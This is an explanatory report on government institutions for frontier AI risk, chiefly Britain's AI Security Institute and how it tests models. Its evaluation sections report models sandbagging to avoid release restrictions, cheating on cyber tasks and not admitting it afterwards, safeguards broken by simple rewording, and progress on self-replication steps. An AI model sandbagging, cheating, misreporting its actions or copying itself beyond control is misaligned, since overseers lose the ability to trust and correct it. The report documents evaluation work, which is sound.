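# Government institutions for frontier AI risk in national AI policy

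## What these institutions are and why governments create them

Since 2023, several governments have created public bodies to study, test or regulate the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes, state-backed technical offices that test advanced AI, in November 2023, the month of a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. Less than a year later, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counted seven jurisdictions with an institute or something close to one: Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. Some governments have preferred expert councils, and others have given an office legal powers over companies. The bodies' powers differ greatly, but all are concerned with severe harm from AI, which national AI policies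 rarely covered a few years earlier.

### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that run on them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as drafting a contract, writing software and explaining a chemistry experiment, whereas a program that only reads X-rays is narrow. The governments at Bletchley defined the frontier in their joint declaration as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and they added narrow systems that could do comparable harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that over 100 experts helped to prepare, gives nearly the same definition. The models that count as frontier change over time, and those from 2023 no longer qualify, so officials with a frontier mandate have to keep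 learning about new systems.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale. The usual example is someone with little training who tries to make a biological weapon, with a model correcting the mistakes that would otherwise have stopped the attempt. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out meaningful help to such novices. Another example is an attack on essential services such as power or water. It is not settled how large or how likely the harm must be. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of defined harms and risk thresholds first among ten gaps in British policy. Without a threshold, testers can describe what a model does but cannot pass or fail it.

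Loss of control occurs when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. A House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate distinguishes passive from active loss of control. In the passive form, people stop supervising the system, perhaps because it makes decisions too fast or because they trust it too much. For example, engineers at a power company might approve every switching decision an AI system proposes because none of them has time to check. In the active form, the system works against control, for instance by copying itself to outside servers before its operators can shut it down. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on the active form and on cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They write that active loss of control requires a system with sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives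 it the opportunity.

Experts disagree sharply about how likely any of this is. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem first. Officials have not settled on a definition of loss of control either. In February 2026 a British parliamentarian asked the technology department how it defines the term. The minister's reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), described the government's research on the subject but gave no definition.

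An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Testers may give a model a series of hacking exercises and count how many it solves, or present a forbidden request in many disguised forms. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have defeated safeguards simply by rewriting a harmful question in the past tense. They also describe models that recognise when they are being tested and models that score lower after learning that a high score would restrict their release. A bad result proves that a dangerous ability exists, so it is stronger evidence than a good result, which may only mean that the testers missed the ability.

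Pre-deployment access is permission for an outside body to test a model before its release. A company might give government testers access to a model a few weeks before the public, leaving time to fix any weaknesses they find. Where no law requires this access, the company can refuse. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic, an American developer, had withheld its latest model from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

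### What the early strategies wanted

Governments were writing national AI strategies before they took up concerns about frontier AI risk. Canada published its strategy in 2017 and Britain in 2021. *Strategic AI Governance* (2024) brings together several earlier reviews of such strategies, including one of 34 national plans from October 2016 to January 2020 and another of 14 policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. The narratives are much alike: AI is an opportunity, the state should lead, and the nation has its own path to follow.

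President Donald Trump's executive order of 11 February 2019, the Federal Register's *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), is a clear specimen. It set federal agencies six objectives:

- sustained investment in research
- better access to federal data and computing
- fewer barriers to the use of AI
- technical standards
- training for researchers and users
- a plan to protect the American lead from rivals

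The dangers the order mentions are foreign acquisition of American technology, attacks by malicious actors, and threats to privacy, civil liberties and public trust. It does not mention catastrophic risk or loss of control. Even its definition of artificial intelligence is budgetary, "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", followed by a list of the kinds of research and equipment that count.

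India's June 2018 paper had a different emphasis but a similar plan. The *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, by the government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, carried the slogan #AIforAll and deliberately left out costs, which the think tank's chief executive wanted to settle after wider consultation. According to the contents list in *NITI Aayog releases a Discussion Paper on "National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence"* (2018), the paper covers healthcare, agriculture, education, cities and transport, then research, skills and faster adoption. Abraham, Hickok and colleagues welcomed it in *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper* (2018) and listed the issues it took up, including privacy, security, ethics, fairness, transparency and accountability. These are real risks, but they have more to do with how systems already in use treat individuals than with disaster on a national scale.

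In Europe, the European Commission wanted to compete with China and the United States while respecting European values, and most member states followed with their own strategies. *European Strategy on AI* (Foffano, Scantamburlo and colleagues, 2020) compares the investment plans in 15 of them. The pattern has continued. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of African strategies, describes governments that treat AI first as a development opportunity and generally give risk lower priority, with safety work focused mostly on near-term problems. Nigeria, for example, ties AI to its goal of a trillion-dollar economy.

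General-purpose models were weak in 2018 and 2019, and few people outside a small research community thought about severe risk from them, so it would be unfair to read the early strategies' silence on it as negligence. The strategies matter because, by the time governments began to worry about catastrophe, they already had ministries, budgets and targets for promotion, meaning policy to increase the development and use of AI for economic benefit. The new bodies had to fit into this existing structure.

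### Why a government might want its own body

Whittlestone and Clark made the case for government monitoring of AI in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), two years before the first institute was created. Governments collect figures on inflation and traffic because they cannot manage either without them. They had nothing comparable for AI and instead convened experts case by case, which Whittlestone and Clark thought too slow. One of their models was work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American measurement and standards agency, which tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems in 2019 and found marked differences in performance between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark's proposal was modest by present standards. They wanted officials to test products that any customer could buy, and they expressly did not ask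 for privileged access to what companies held internally.

That limit is hard to keep for frontier AI because developers know much more about their models than the state does. Their staff have seen the training data, the results of internal tests and any safety problems that came up along the way. Bengio and colleagues find that much of this information stays private. There are good reasons for some of the secrecy, such as intellectual property and security, but outsiders cannot easily work around it. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so no university can build another one to check it. The leading companies also run internal systems that are more capable than anything they sell.

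Governments also create these institutions because AI models can harm people who had no part in the sale between developer and customer, such as a hospital that loses its records to an attacker who used a model. Economists call such harm an externality, and companies tend to spend too little on preventing it. Competition makes this worse, since a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. The argument is sound, but it supports liability law or regulation at least as well as it supports a government testing laboratory. Testing alone does not change a company's incentives, though publicity or the prospect of legislation might.

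Governments also create these institutions so that ministers have their own source of expert advice. Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments built no capacity of their own, companies would pay for monitoring schemes that served narrow commercial interests, and officials would legislate in a hurry after unpleasant surprises. Major laws take years to pass, during which the best models improve from month to month. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer and an adviser to the British prime minister at the time, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that "the relative speed of the technology compared to the institutions like governments" kept her awake. In-house experts can at least help ministers understand new capabilities sooner.

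Governments need not do all of this work themselves. Whittlestone and Clark expected officials to set the aims and outside researchers to do part of the measuring. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) adds that capacity inside government is only half of what is needed, since developers must also provide access. Araujo and colleagues record complaints that the first institutes specialise too narrowly, duplicate the work of standards bodies, and are too close to industry. The last complaint bears on the hope for independent advice, because an institute that depends on companies for its models and recruits some of its staff from them is only partly independent.

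### Five types of body

| Type | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory body | Review evidence and counsel ministers | Demand information from companies, or bind ministers to its advice |
| Testing institute | Evaluate models, carry out research, report its findings | Compel a company to hand over a model or delay a release |
| Standards body | Write common methods and technical specifications | Make anyone follow them, unless a law or contract does so |
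| Regulator | Require information or changes, and penalise companies | Go beyond the powers in its statute |
| Coordinating office | Divide work among ministries and track risks across them | Give orders to companies |

The Expert Advisory Panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is an example of an international advisory body. Its members, nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, gave technical feedback on drafts of the report but did not endorse any policy. A national advisory council plays a similar role for one government, though it may also recommend policies.

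Testing institutes are the newest of the five. Araujo and colleagues describe the British, American and Japanese ones as technical and governmental, with a clear safety mandate and no regulatory powers. They see the lack of powers as an advantage, because it lets a small expert office move quickly and avoid political fights. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee sees it as a weakness. It writes that AISI "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor any action when the public and company assessments of a model differ.

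Standards bodies work more slowly and more widely. In the 2019 American order, the president told NIST to plan the federal role in developing AI standards, a task that gave it no authority over developers. The clearest example of a regulator in this field is the European Union's AI Office, whose mandate covers the Union's whole AI market. The same American order assigned coordination to a committee of the National Science and Technology Council, which brings federal agencies together. Britain set up a Central AI Risk Function in 2023, initially inside the technology department, to coordinate work on AI risks.

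Real institutions combine these types. The AI Office also evaluates models, and the American testing institute started inside NIST. AISI describes itself as a directorate of a ministry, but it can also act as an adviser, as in its letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, dated 29 November (AI Security Institute, 2026).

### Seven questions

Two offices with nearly the same title may have little in common, but they can be compared by asking the same seven questions about each.

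1. What is the mandate? Officials who must deal with severe risk alone will choose different work from officials who must also promote the industry.

2. Where does the body sit? In 2024 the British institute belonged to the science and technology ministry, the American one to the Department of Commerce and the Japanese one to the economy ministry. All three ministries also had economic growth or innovation to look after. A place near the head of government or the security services would bring other priorities, and other secrets.

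3. What is its legal basis? A body that a legislature created by statute usually needs another statute to abolish it. A minister who set one up by decision can rename it, redirect it or close it in the same way.

4. How does it get access to models? The choices run from buying the public product, through voluntary agreements, to a legal right to demand access. Timing counts as well, since access on the day of release leaves no room to repair anything.

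5. What can it do with a bad result? Its staff may be able to tell only the developer, or they may also warn ministers or the public. Few can delay a release or impose a fine.

6. What money and staff has it? Published figures need care. For 2024 Araujo and colleagues list £100 million until 2030 for the British institute, $10 million for a single budget period for the American one, and €46.5 million in setup money for the AI Office. These sums cover different periods and different jobs, so they do not make a ranking.

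7. Does it publish? Of the three institutes in the first wave, only the British one had published significant work on concrete evaluations by October 2024. Outsiders cannot check tests that they never see. On the other hand, a full account of how a model helped with a pathogen could itself help an attacker, so some of the most important results may have to stay confidential.

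## Britain from 2021 to 2025: a growth strategy, a safety institute and a change of name

Britain published its national AI strategy in September 2021. Unlike most early strategies, it contains a few paragraphs on catastrophic risk. Over the next four years, ministers set up an institute to work on such risks, with its own staff and budget, and then redefined its purpose. Britain passed no law on frontier AI during this period, and growth remained a government aim throughout.

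### The strategy and the white paper

The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) is a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower". Ministers wanted more AI discoveries made and sold in the country, the largest possible gains in growth and productivity, and the world's "most trusted and pro-innovation" system of AI governance. By the government's count, it had invested more than £2.3 billion in AI since 2014.

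The government also wrote that it took seriously the long-term risk of non-aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a person's whose aims differ from what people intend. But its "first focus" was on systems that already existed, and its commitments on severe risk were modest. The Office for AI, a policy team, would coordinate an assessment of long-term risks and of the government's own technical expertise. Officials would also work with defence, the security services and researchers on preventing catastrophe, a task listed among the actions for the "next 12 months and beyond". The passage on long-term risk sets no budget and creates no new body.

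The UK government published its white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* on 29 March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, did not intend to introduce new legislation at first, because rushing to legislate might burden businesses. Existing regulators would instead apply five non-statutory principles in their own sectors, and there would be no new AI regulator.

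The plan was weakest on foundation models, general-purpose models that many firms adapt for their own products. The white paper acknowledges that these models were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit, yet calls specific action on them "premature". It raises one possible measure, a legal duty to report models above a certain size. A box on risk assessment gives existential risk from AGI, alongside biosecurity, as an example of a "high impact but low probability" risk for a central team to monitor. The same box says that a pro-innovation approach means tolerating some risk. Caution about legislating was defensible when researchers disagreed about what the models could do, but it left no regulator clearly responsible for the most general systems.

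### A taskforce changes its purpose

On 24 April 2023 the government announced an initial £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the taskforce would invest the money in model infrastructure and public service procurement, with the first pilots in public services due within six months. The announcement cites research suggesting that broad adoption of such models could triple national productivity growth. It presents safety mostly as a way to build public trust and so increase adoption, although Donelan called safety and reliability "the greatest capability we can develop". The government modelled the taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce of the COVID-19 pandemic, a small expert team with unusual freedom to make decisions.

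Within two months, the emphasis had shifted towards safety. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, dated 18 June, described safety research as a key focus for the taskforce before a global summit that autumn. Hogarth, a technology investor, would report directly to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models.

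On 7 September the team became the Frontier AI Taskforce. According to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, the new name reflected the team's role in evaluating systems that could threaten public safety and global security. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) defined its mission as building a research team to evaluate risk at the frontier, so that companies would not be "marking their own homework". The report does not mention procurement or public service pilots.

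The change of purpose makes it unclear how much of the £100 million was for safety. In April the government announced the money for infrastructure and procurement, but in November it cited the same sum as evidence that Britain was spending more on AI safety than any other country. Neither text gives a breakdown. Even if all of it had gone to safety, it would have been much less than the roughly £900 million the government committed in the same period to a new supercomputer and a computing network for AI researchers.

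When Hogarth arrived in June, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had roughly 1,500 civil servants, and only one of them was a frontier AI researcher, with three years' experience. Hogarth tracked progress by the combined frontier experience of the team's researchers, which reached over 50 years in September and, as Hogarth (2023) reported on 30 October, 150 years just before the summit. This measure is crude because it does not capture what the researchers could test, but the starting figure of three shows how poorly placed the department had been to check any company's claims. Recruits came from DeepMind, Microsoft and several non-profit safety groups. The taskforce turned to partners for skills it lacked, including ARC Evals, which tested whether models could copy themselves and acquire resources, and the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits.

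### The end of the AI Council

Britain already had an advisory body on AI, the AI Council, which ministers set up in 2019. Its 19 members, who met quarterly, included executives from BT, Mastercard and DeepMind as well as university researchers. The UK government's *AI Council* describes the council's role as supporting the growth of AI and promoting its use, and one of the council's main areas of focus was "tackling negative perceptions" of the technology. In January 2021 the council published a roadmap of 16 recommendations, chiefly that Britain should have a national AI strategy. When the strategy appeared that September, ministers promised to "renew and strengthen" the council's role.

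Ministers let the AI Council lapse. It met for the last time on 21 June 2023, three days after Hogarth's appointment was announced. The UK government's *AI Council* (2023), a notice of 7 July, said that members' terms, which could last up to three years, were coming to an end and that DSIT would set up a wider group of expert advisers covering all its work. It did not explain why ministers appointed no successors. More than three months later, *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce* (Scully, 2023), a minister's written answer, still said that DSIT "will be establishing" the wider group.

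In September the government disbanded a second board, which had advised it on data ethics. Its interim chair, the Cambridge professor Neil Lawrence, who had also sat on the AI Council, told reporters that "there was no conversation with me" beforehand, according to Computer Weekly.

The AI Council, a group of outside advisers, recalled in a paper on foundation models that it had called for rapid government action on them in December 2022, three months before ministers declared regulation premature. But a committee that meets four times a year can only urge action. It cannot spend a month trying to break a model's safeguards, as full-time staff inside a ministry can, and most of its members, unlike those staff, could not have seen the classified material needed to judge whether a model's advice on a pathogen was dangerous.

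The council's members, however, spoke as individuals and published recommendations under their own names, while the taskforce's researchers worked for a government department. The taskforce had an external advisory board, but its members included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the deputy national security adviser, as well as scientists such as Yoshua Bengio. Serving officials can bring secret knowledge to a board, but they are unlikely to criticise the government in public. The council had also covered skills and data sharing, which were not part of the new research team's job.

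### Bletchley

Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Representatives of 28 countries, including the United States, China and India, and of the European Union agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration begins with the benefits of AI for health, education, science and growth, followed by familiar concerns such as fairness and privacy. It then addresses frontier AI, in which the governments saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern, along with "unintended issues of control".

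No national strategy of the previous decade had put so many governments behind that sentence. Getting them to agree meant making the declaration non-binding. It contains no threshold for catastrophic harm and no duty to test, and it lets countries classify risks according to national circumstances. It also recommends a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, wording close to that of the British white paper.

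On the second day, a smaller group went further and made a voluntary commitment to a plan for testing models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union, together with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China was not among them. The UK government announced that models would be tested before and after deployment, with a role for governments where national security, safety or society was at stake. The summit also commissioned Bengio's international review of the science, for which the new British institute would provide the secretariat.

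### What the institute was for

Sunak had announced the AI Safety Institute a week earlier, on 26 October, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter to a House of Lords committee. The UK government published the institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), on 2 November. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and ministers gave it three functions.

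The first was to evaluate advanced systems in four areas:

- dual-use capabilities, such as help with cybercrime, disinformation or biological and chemical weapons
- societal impacts, including bias, discrimination, manipulation and effects on democracy
- the safety and security of the systems, chiefly how well their safeguards withstand attack
- loss of control, for example whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people intervene

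The second function was to do basic research that industry neglected, including research on evaluation itself. The third was to pass information between companies, governments, researchers and the public. Competition law and trade secrets limit what rival developers can tell each other, and the government thought the institute could act as a trusted intermediary.

The document also states that the institute would not regulate companies, certify any system as safe, or be responsible for decisions to release one. Ministers justified a public body partly by arguing that only governments can run tests that require very sensitive national security knowledge. They also kept the economic argument of the earlier texts, writing that safer AI would "pave the way for increased adoption".

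The institute took over the taskforce's research team and its chair. The rest of the taskforce's mission, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening national capability, stayed with policy teams in DSIT. The staff promoting AI and the staff testing it were therefore separate but answered to the same secretary of state. Ministers promised to fund the institute each year for the rest of the decade at the taskforce's 2024 to 2025 level, provided it could show it still needed the money. The £100 million was therefore the initial investment in the taskforce, though some later summaries describe it as the total up to 2030.

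This work depended on access to companies' models, which the institute could not demand. In June the leading companies had promised the taskforce "early or priority access" to their models. That promise did not automatically extend to the institute, and in the founding document the government stated only that it "will seek" the same access. The companies cooperated at first, and *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024) reported that by February 2024 the institute had started testing leading companies' models before their release. The institute still has no legal power to demand access, and *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that only legislation could change this.

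Recruitment went better than sceptics had expected. Hogarth reported 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and planned for 50 to 60 by the end of the year. Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, became a research director, and Jade Leung joined from OpenAI. Hogarth had also announced Rumman Chowdhury's appointment as a research director in October, but she did not stay in the post. The AI Security Institute now has over 100 technical staff, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it attracted them despite paying less than the private sector.

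### From safety to security

Labour replaced the Conservatives in government in July 2024. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, aimed to build one of the world's largest centres of AI innovation, according to a ministerial statement (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The plan was meant to promote AI, but the cybersecurity publication Assured (2025) reports that it also included continued funding for the institute's work.

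Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, linked economic growth to managing AI's risks in a speech on 14 February. *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* rejects "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and presents AI as a way out of a decade of slow growth, then adds that none of this is possible without mitigating the risks. Donelan had made much the same argument in 2023, but Kyle differed on which risks mattered, and the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute that day.

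The table compares the institute's founding document with *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government's announcement of the new name.

| Subject | November 2023 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Minimise surprise to Britain and humanity from advances in AI | Build scientific evidence on the most serious risks, to help policymakers keep the country safe |
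| Weapons and cyber-attacks | Included | Included, and now at the centre |
| Crime | Cybercrime | Fraud and child sexual abuse as well, with a new criminal misuse team |
| Bias | Included under societal impacts | Expressly excluded |
| Freedom of speech | Not listed | Expressly excluded |
| Manipulation and effects on democracy | Included | No specific task, though Kyle spoke of protecting democratic values |
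| Loss of control | One of four evaluation areas | Not mentioned |
| Main partners | Companies, universities, civil society, other governments and the security community | Home Office, defence scientists and the security community |
| Power over companies | None | None added |
| Link to growth | Safer AI leads to more adoption | Public confidence leads to more adoption |

The press release explicitly excluded bias. Its omission of loss of control is weaker evidence, because a press release is shorter than a founding document and the subject may have been left out for brevity. The new name also used "security" in a new sense, to mean national security and crime. In 2023 the government had defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attackers and AI safety as preventing harm of any kind from AI, so a terrorist's use of a model to make a weapon would have been a safety problem.

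Critics saw the change as a retreat. AI Now, an American research institute, objected to the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It took the partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence, where the models' own cyber vulnerabilities could endanger national security. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* also treated the announcement as a change of strategy and noted that it came three days after the AI Action Summit in Paris. The same press release announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, so the government was seeking economic benefits from a company whose voluntary cooperation its own testers needed. This gives ministers a reason to avoid a quarrel with the company, though it does not prove that anyone softened a test.

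The government said that the institute had only sharpened its focus. Kyle said that its work "won't change", and Hogarth said that it had concentrated on security from the start. DSIT (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name "better reflects" what the institute did. Earlier evidence partly supports this account. Senior security officials had sat on the taskforce's advisory board since September 2023. Hogarth's list of testing priorities from February 2024 had already limited misuse testing to chemical, biological and cyber capabilities, on the grounds that these could cause large-scale harm. The list kept a heading for societal impacts but did not mention bias. The institute had therefore begun to narrow its work a year before the renaming, under a different government.

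On weapons and cyber-attacks, the change is better read as a narrowing of focus, since the institute kept that work and gained partners for it. The critics are right about bias, because ministers removed a real harm from the mandate and named no other body to test frontier models for it. Loss of control is harder to place. The AI Security Institute still lists alignment and control among its research aims, and it continues to study how models persuade people. But loss of control could easily drop out of a security mandate, because security work usually starts from an adversary, and a system that escapes its operators' control may have no adversary behind it. No statute protects the research on control or persuasion, and Kyle changed the mandate with only a speech and a press release.

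## How Britain's institute tests models and what it has found

AISI has tested more than 30 frontier models since November 2023. Each evaluation begins with an agreement about access. The testers then choose a risk, build tasks, run the model many times and compare its scores with those of people or earlier models, and their choices can change the result considerably. The evaluation ends with a decision about how much to publish.

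### Access and the choice of a risk

Developers voluntarily agree terms with AISI, then give its testers access to the model. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, whose first edition of December 2025 is still the latest, testers sometimes get access before release, and sometimes to a version with different safeguards from the public one. They often cannot fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples), though anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download. Access can also lapse, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe a 17-day interruption in autumn 2026.

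In its first year, AISI concentrated on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones in general ability. A small team also has to choose which risks to test for. In AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's evaluation institute recommends first identifying the decision a test should inform, who will make that decision and what result would change it. For example, a biosecurity official needs to know how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory, and would learn little from its score in a chemistry exam.

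The Trends Report keeps to the four areas in the institute's founding document, from dual-use capabilities to loss of control, and adds autonomous work.

### Tasks, tools and scores

In AISI's basic cyber test, testers hide a string of characters, the "flag", inside a simulated computer system, and the model has to reach it by exploiting the system's weaknesses. AISI has 96 of these narrow tasks at four levels, from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that usually require ten years' experience in security. It also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it.

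In chemistry and biology, AISI uses two sets of open-ended questions, each with more than 280 questions, and longer tasks in which the model writes instructions for a laboratory procedure. Other models grade the instructions from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means something essential is missing. AISI had some of the procedures carried out in a laboratory to check whether the grades were valid.

Testers then surround the model with a scaffold, software that lets it act as an agent, using tools and carrying out a task over many steps. AISI's own testing software, Inspect, supports tool use, long dialogues and grading by other models. AISI released it publicly in April 2024 and has since added programs that isolate the agents under test, help staff follow what an agent did, and stop a test once the estimate is precise enough. In June 2026 it published an engineering playbook as a design for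 other organisations' testing platforms. Several other national institutes already use Inspect, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Shared software makes results easier to compare across countries, but a fault in it would affect the results of every institute using it.

Because a model may solve a task once and fail it the next time, testers normally repeat each task ten times. They record the share of successes for each task and average across tasks. AISI calculates the uncertainty as the standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the tasks' success rates and n is the number of tasks. If s is 0.4, the standard error is about 5 percentage points with 70 tasks and about 14 with 8. A model whose score rises from 30% to 40% on eight expert-level tasks may therefore not have improved.

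People with doctorates or similar experience averaged 38% on AISI's biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions. By 2025 the best models scored about 61% on the biology questions, a relative improvement of 60% over the experts.

### Safeguards, repairs and publication

A separate team tests safeguards by acting as attackers and trying to get answers that the developer's rules forbid. AISI has broken through the safeguards of every system it has tested, so the useful measure is how much work an attack takes. For requests about biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the safeguards of one leading system and more than 7 hours to defeat those of another released six months later. Safeguards were much weaker for other kinds of request and at some other companies. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, capability explained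 less than a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort a developer puts into them.

Until December 2025, AISI shared its results mainly with government and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, though that count doesn't show how many were fixed. AISI calls finding and fixing vulnerabilities a key part of its work with developers, and in September 2025 it published an account of voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI on model security.

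The Trends Report does not name models or companies in its results, so outsiders cannot link a specific finding to a fix. The closest it comes to showing a change is the increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours. AISI attributes such gains to new layers of protection at several companies, but does not say how far its own tests prompted those protections. The Trends Report therefore offers little evidence that testing leads developers to make their models safer, though the claim is plausible.

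Canada's institute advises evaluators to explain their aims and methods but withhold hazardous data and details of attacks, according to AISI's summary of its guidance. Withholding test questions also keeps them out of developers' training data for new models. AISI withholds details of its high-risk tasks for similar reasons, but it has been less consistent about naming models. In 2024 it named the Anthropic and OpenAI models it had tested with the US AI Safety Institute. The Trends Report a year later gave only aggregate results, but in 2026 AISI again published evaluations of named models.

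### Why a failed test does not show that an ability is absent

Tests can miss an ability purely by chance. If a model has a probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, it fails n attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all ten of AISI's usual attempts in about 60% of cases. An attacker who makes a hundred attempts with the same model will almost certainly succeed at least once.

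Results also depend on how many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, testers let an agent use before it has to stop. AISI explains that until recently, raising this limit rarely changed results, because models got stuck early. Newer models keep making progress. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that higher limits changed both the measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. The Decoder reports that the study covered seven benchmarks and that success rates rose by up to 25%, with the clearest gains in cybersecurity and software. A limit that had little effect on results in 2024 can therefore make a 2026 model look weaker than it is.

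Scaffolds have a similar effect. In two weeks of work on the tools and instructions around one leading model, AISI raised the model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points without changing the model itself. Other failures come from the test itself. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 records of test runs, which found refusals and faulty use of tools. A refusal is evidence about a model's safeguards but very little evidence about its ability.

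A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that some models can do this when instructed to. It searched more than 2,700 past test records for signs that models had sandbagged unprompted and found none, though it says its monitors could have missed some cases.

Successful results also need checking, because models sometimes cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* used an automated monitor to look for actions that broke the rules of its cyber tasks, such as searching the internet for the solution. Every model examined had tried to cheat. Rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. More capable models did not cheat more often. Models did not reliably admit what they had done when asked afterwards. AISI's staff read through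 records by hand before publishing a capability result, and to their knowledge no successful cheating has inflated a published score. This manual review takes time, and developers release new models quickly.

### What the tests have found

AISI based the Trends Report on two years of testing, covering models released up to October 2025. The government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presents the report as a way to counter hype and misinformation. The main measurements all rose.

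| Ability | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% success in late 2023 | Over 40% |
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% in late 2023 | 50% |
| Open-ended biology questions | About 40% below experts in 2022 | Up to 60% above experts |
| Simplified steps towards self-replication | Under 5% for the best early 2023 model | Over 60% for two models |

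The self-replication figures come from 11 tasks, such as buying computing power, that a system would have to combine to copy itself across the internet. Models did best at the early stages and struggled to install and maintain a copy. AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions and had seen none try to copy itself unprompted.

AISI also studies what people can do with a model's help. It asked non-experts to write a plan for a demanding laboratory procedure with viruses. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan, compared with a group that used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if one person in ten succeeded with the internet alone, 4.7 times the odds would mean about one in three succeeded with a model. Writing a plan is easier than carrying it out, but AISI reports that novices with access to a model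 could succeed at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies.

These results become outdated quickly. In December 2025 AISI wrote that models still struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that by spring 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of AISI's attack simulations from start to finish.

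AISI has also studied persuasion, in experiments that it published in *Science* on 4 December 2025. Participants gave their views on political issues, discussed them with a model and gave their views again, and the researchers compared the change with that in a control group. To separate the effect of a model's size from that of its training, they gave open models of different sizes the same further training. Larger models were more persuasive, but training a model specifically to persuade made a bigger difference than size, and a small open model with such training could rival much larger ones. A rule that covered only the largest models would therefore miss a small one that somebody had trained for propaganda.

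Models were often less accurate when they were more persuasive. Instructing them to fill the conversation with information was the most effective way to make them persuasive, but it also produced more false claims. Among the open models that AISI had trained in the same way, the larger ones were more accurate, but accuracy varied widely among the commercial models.

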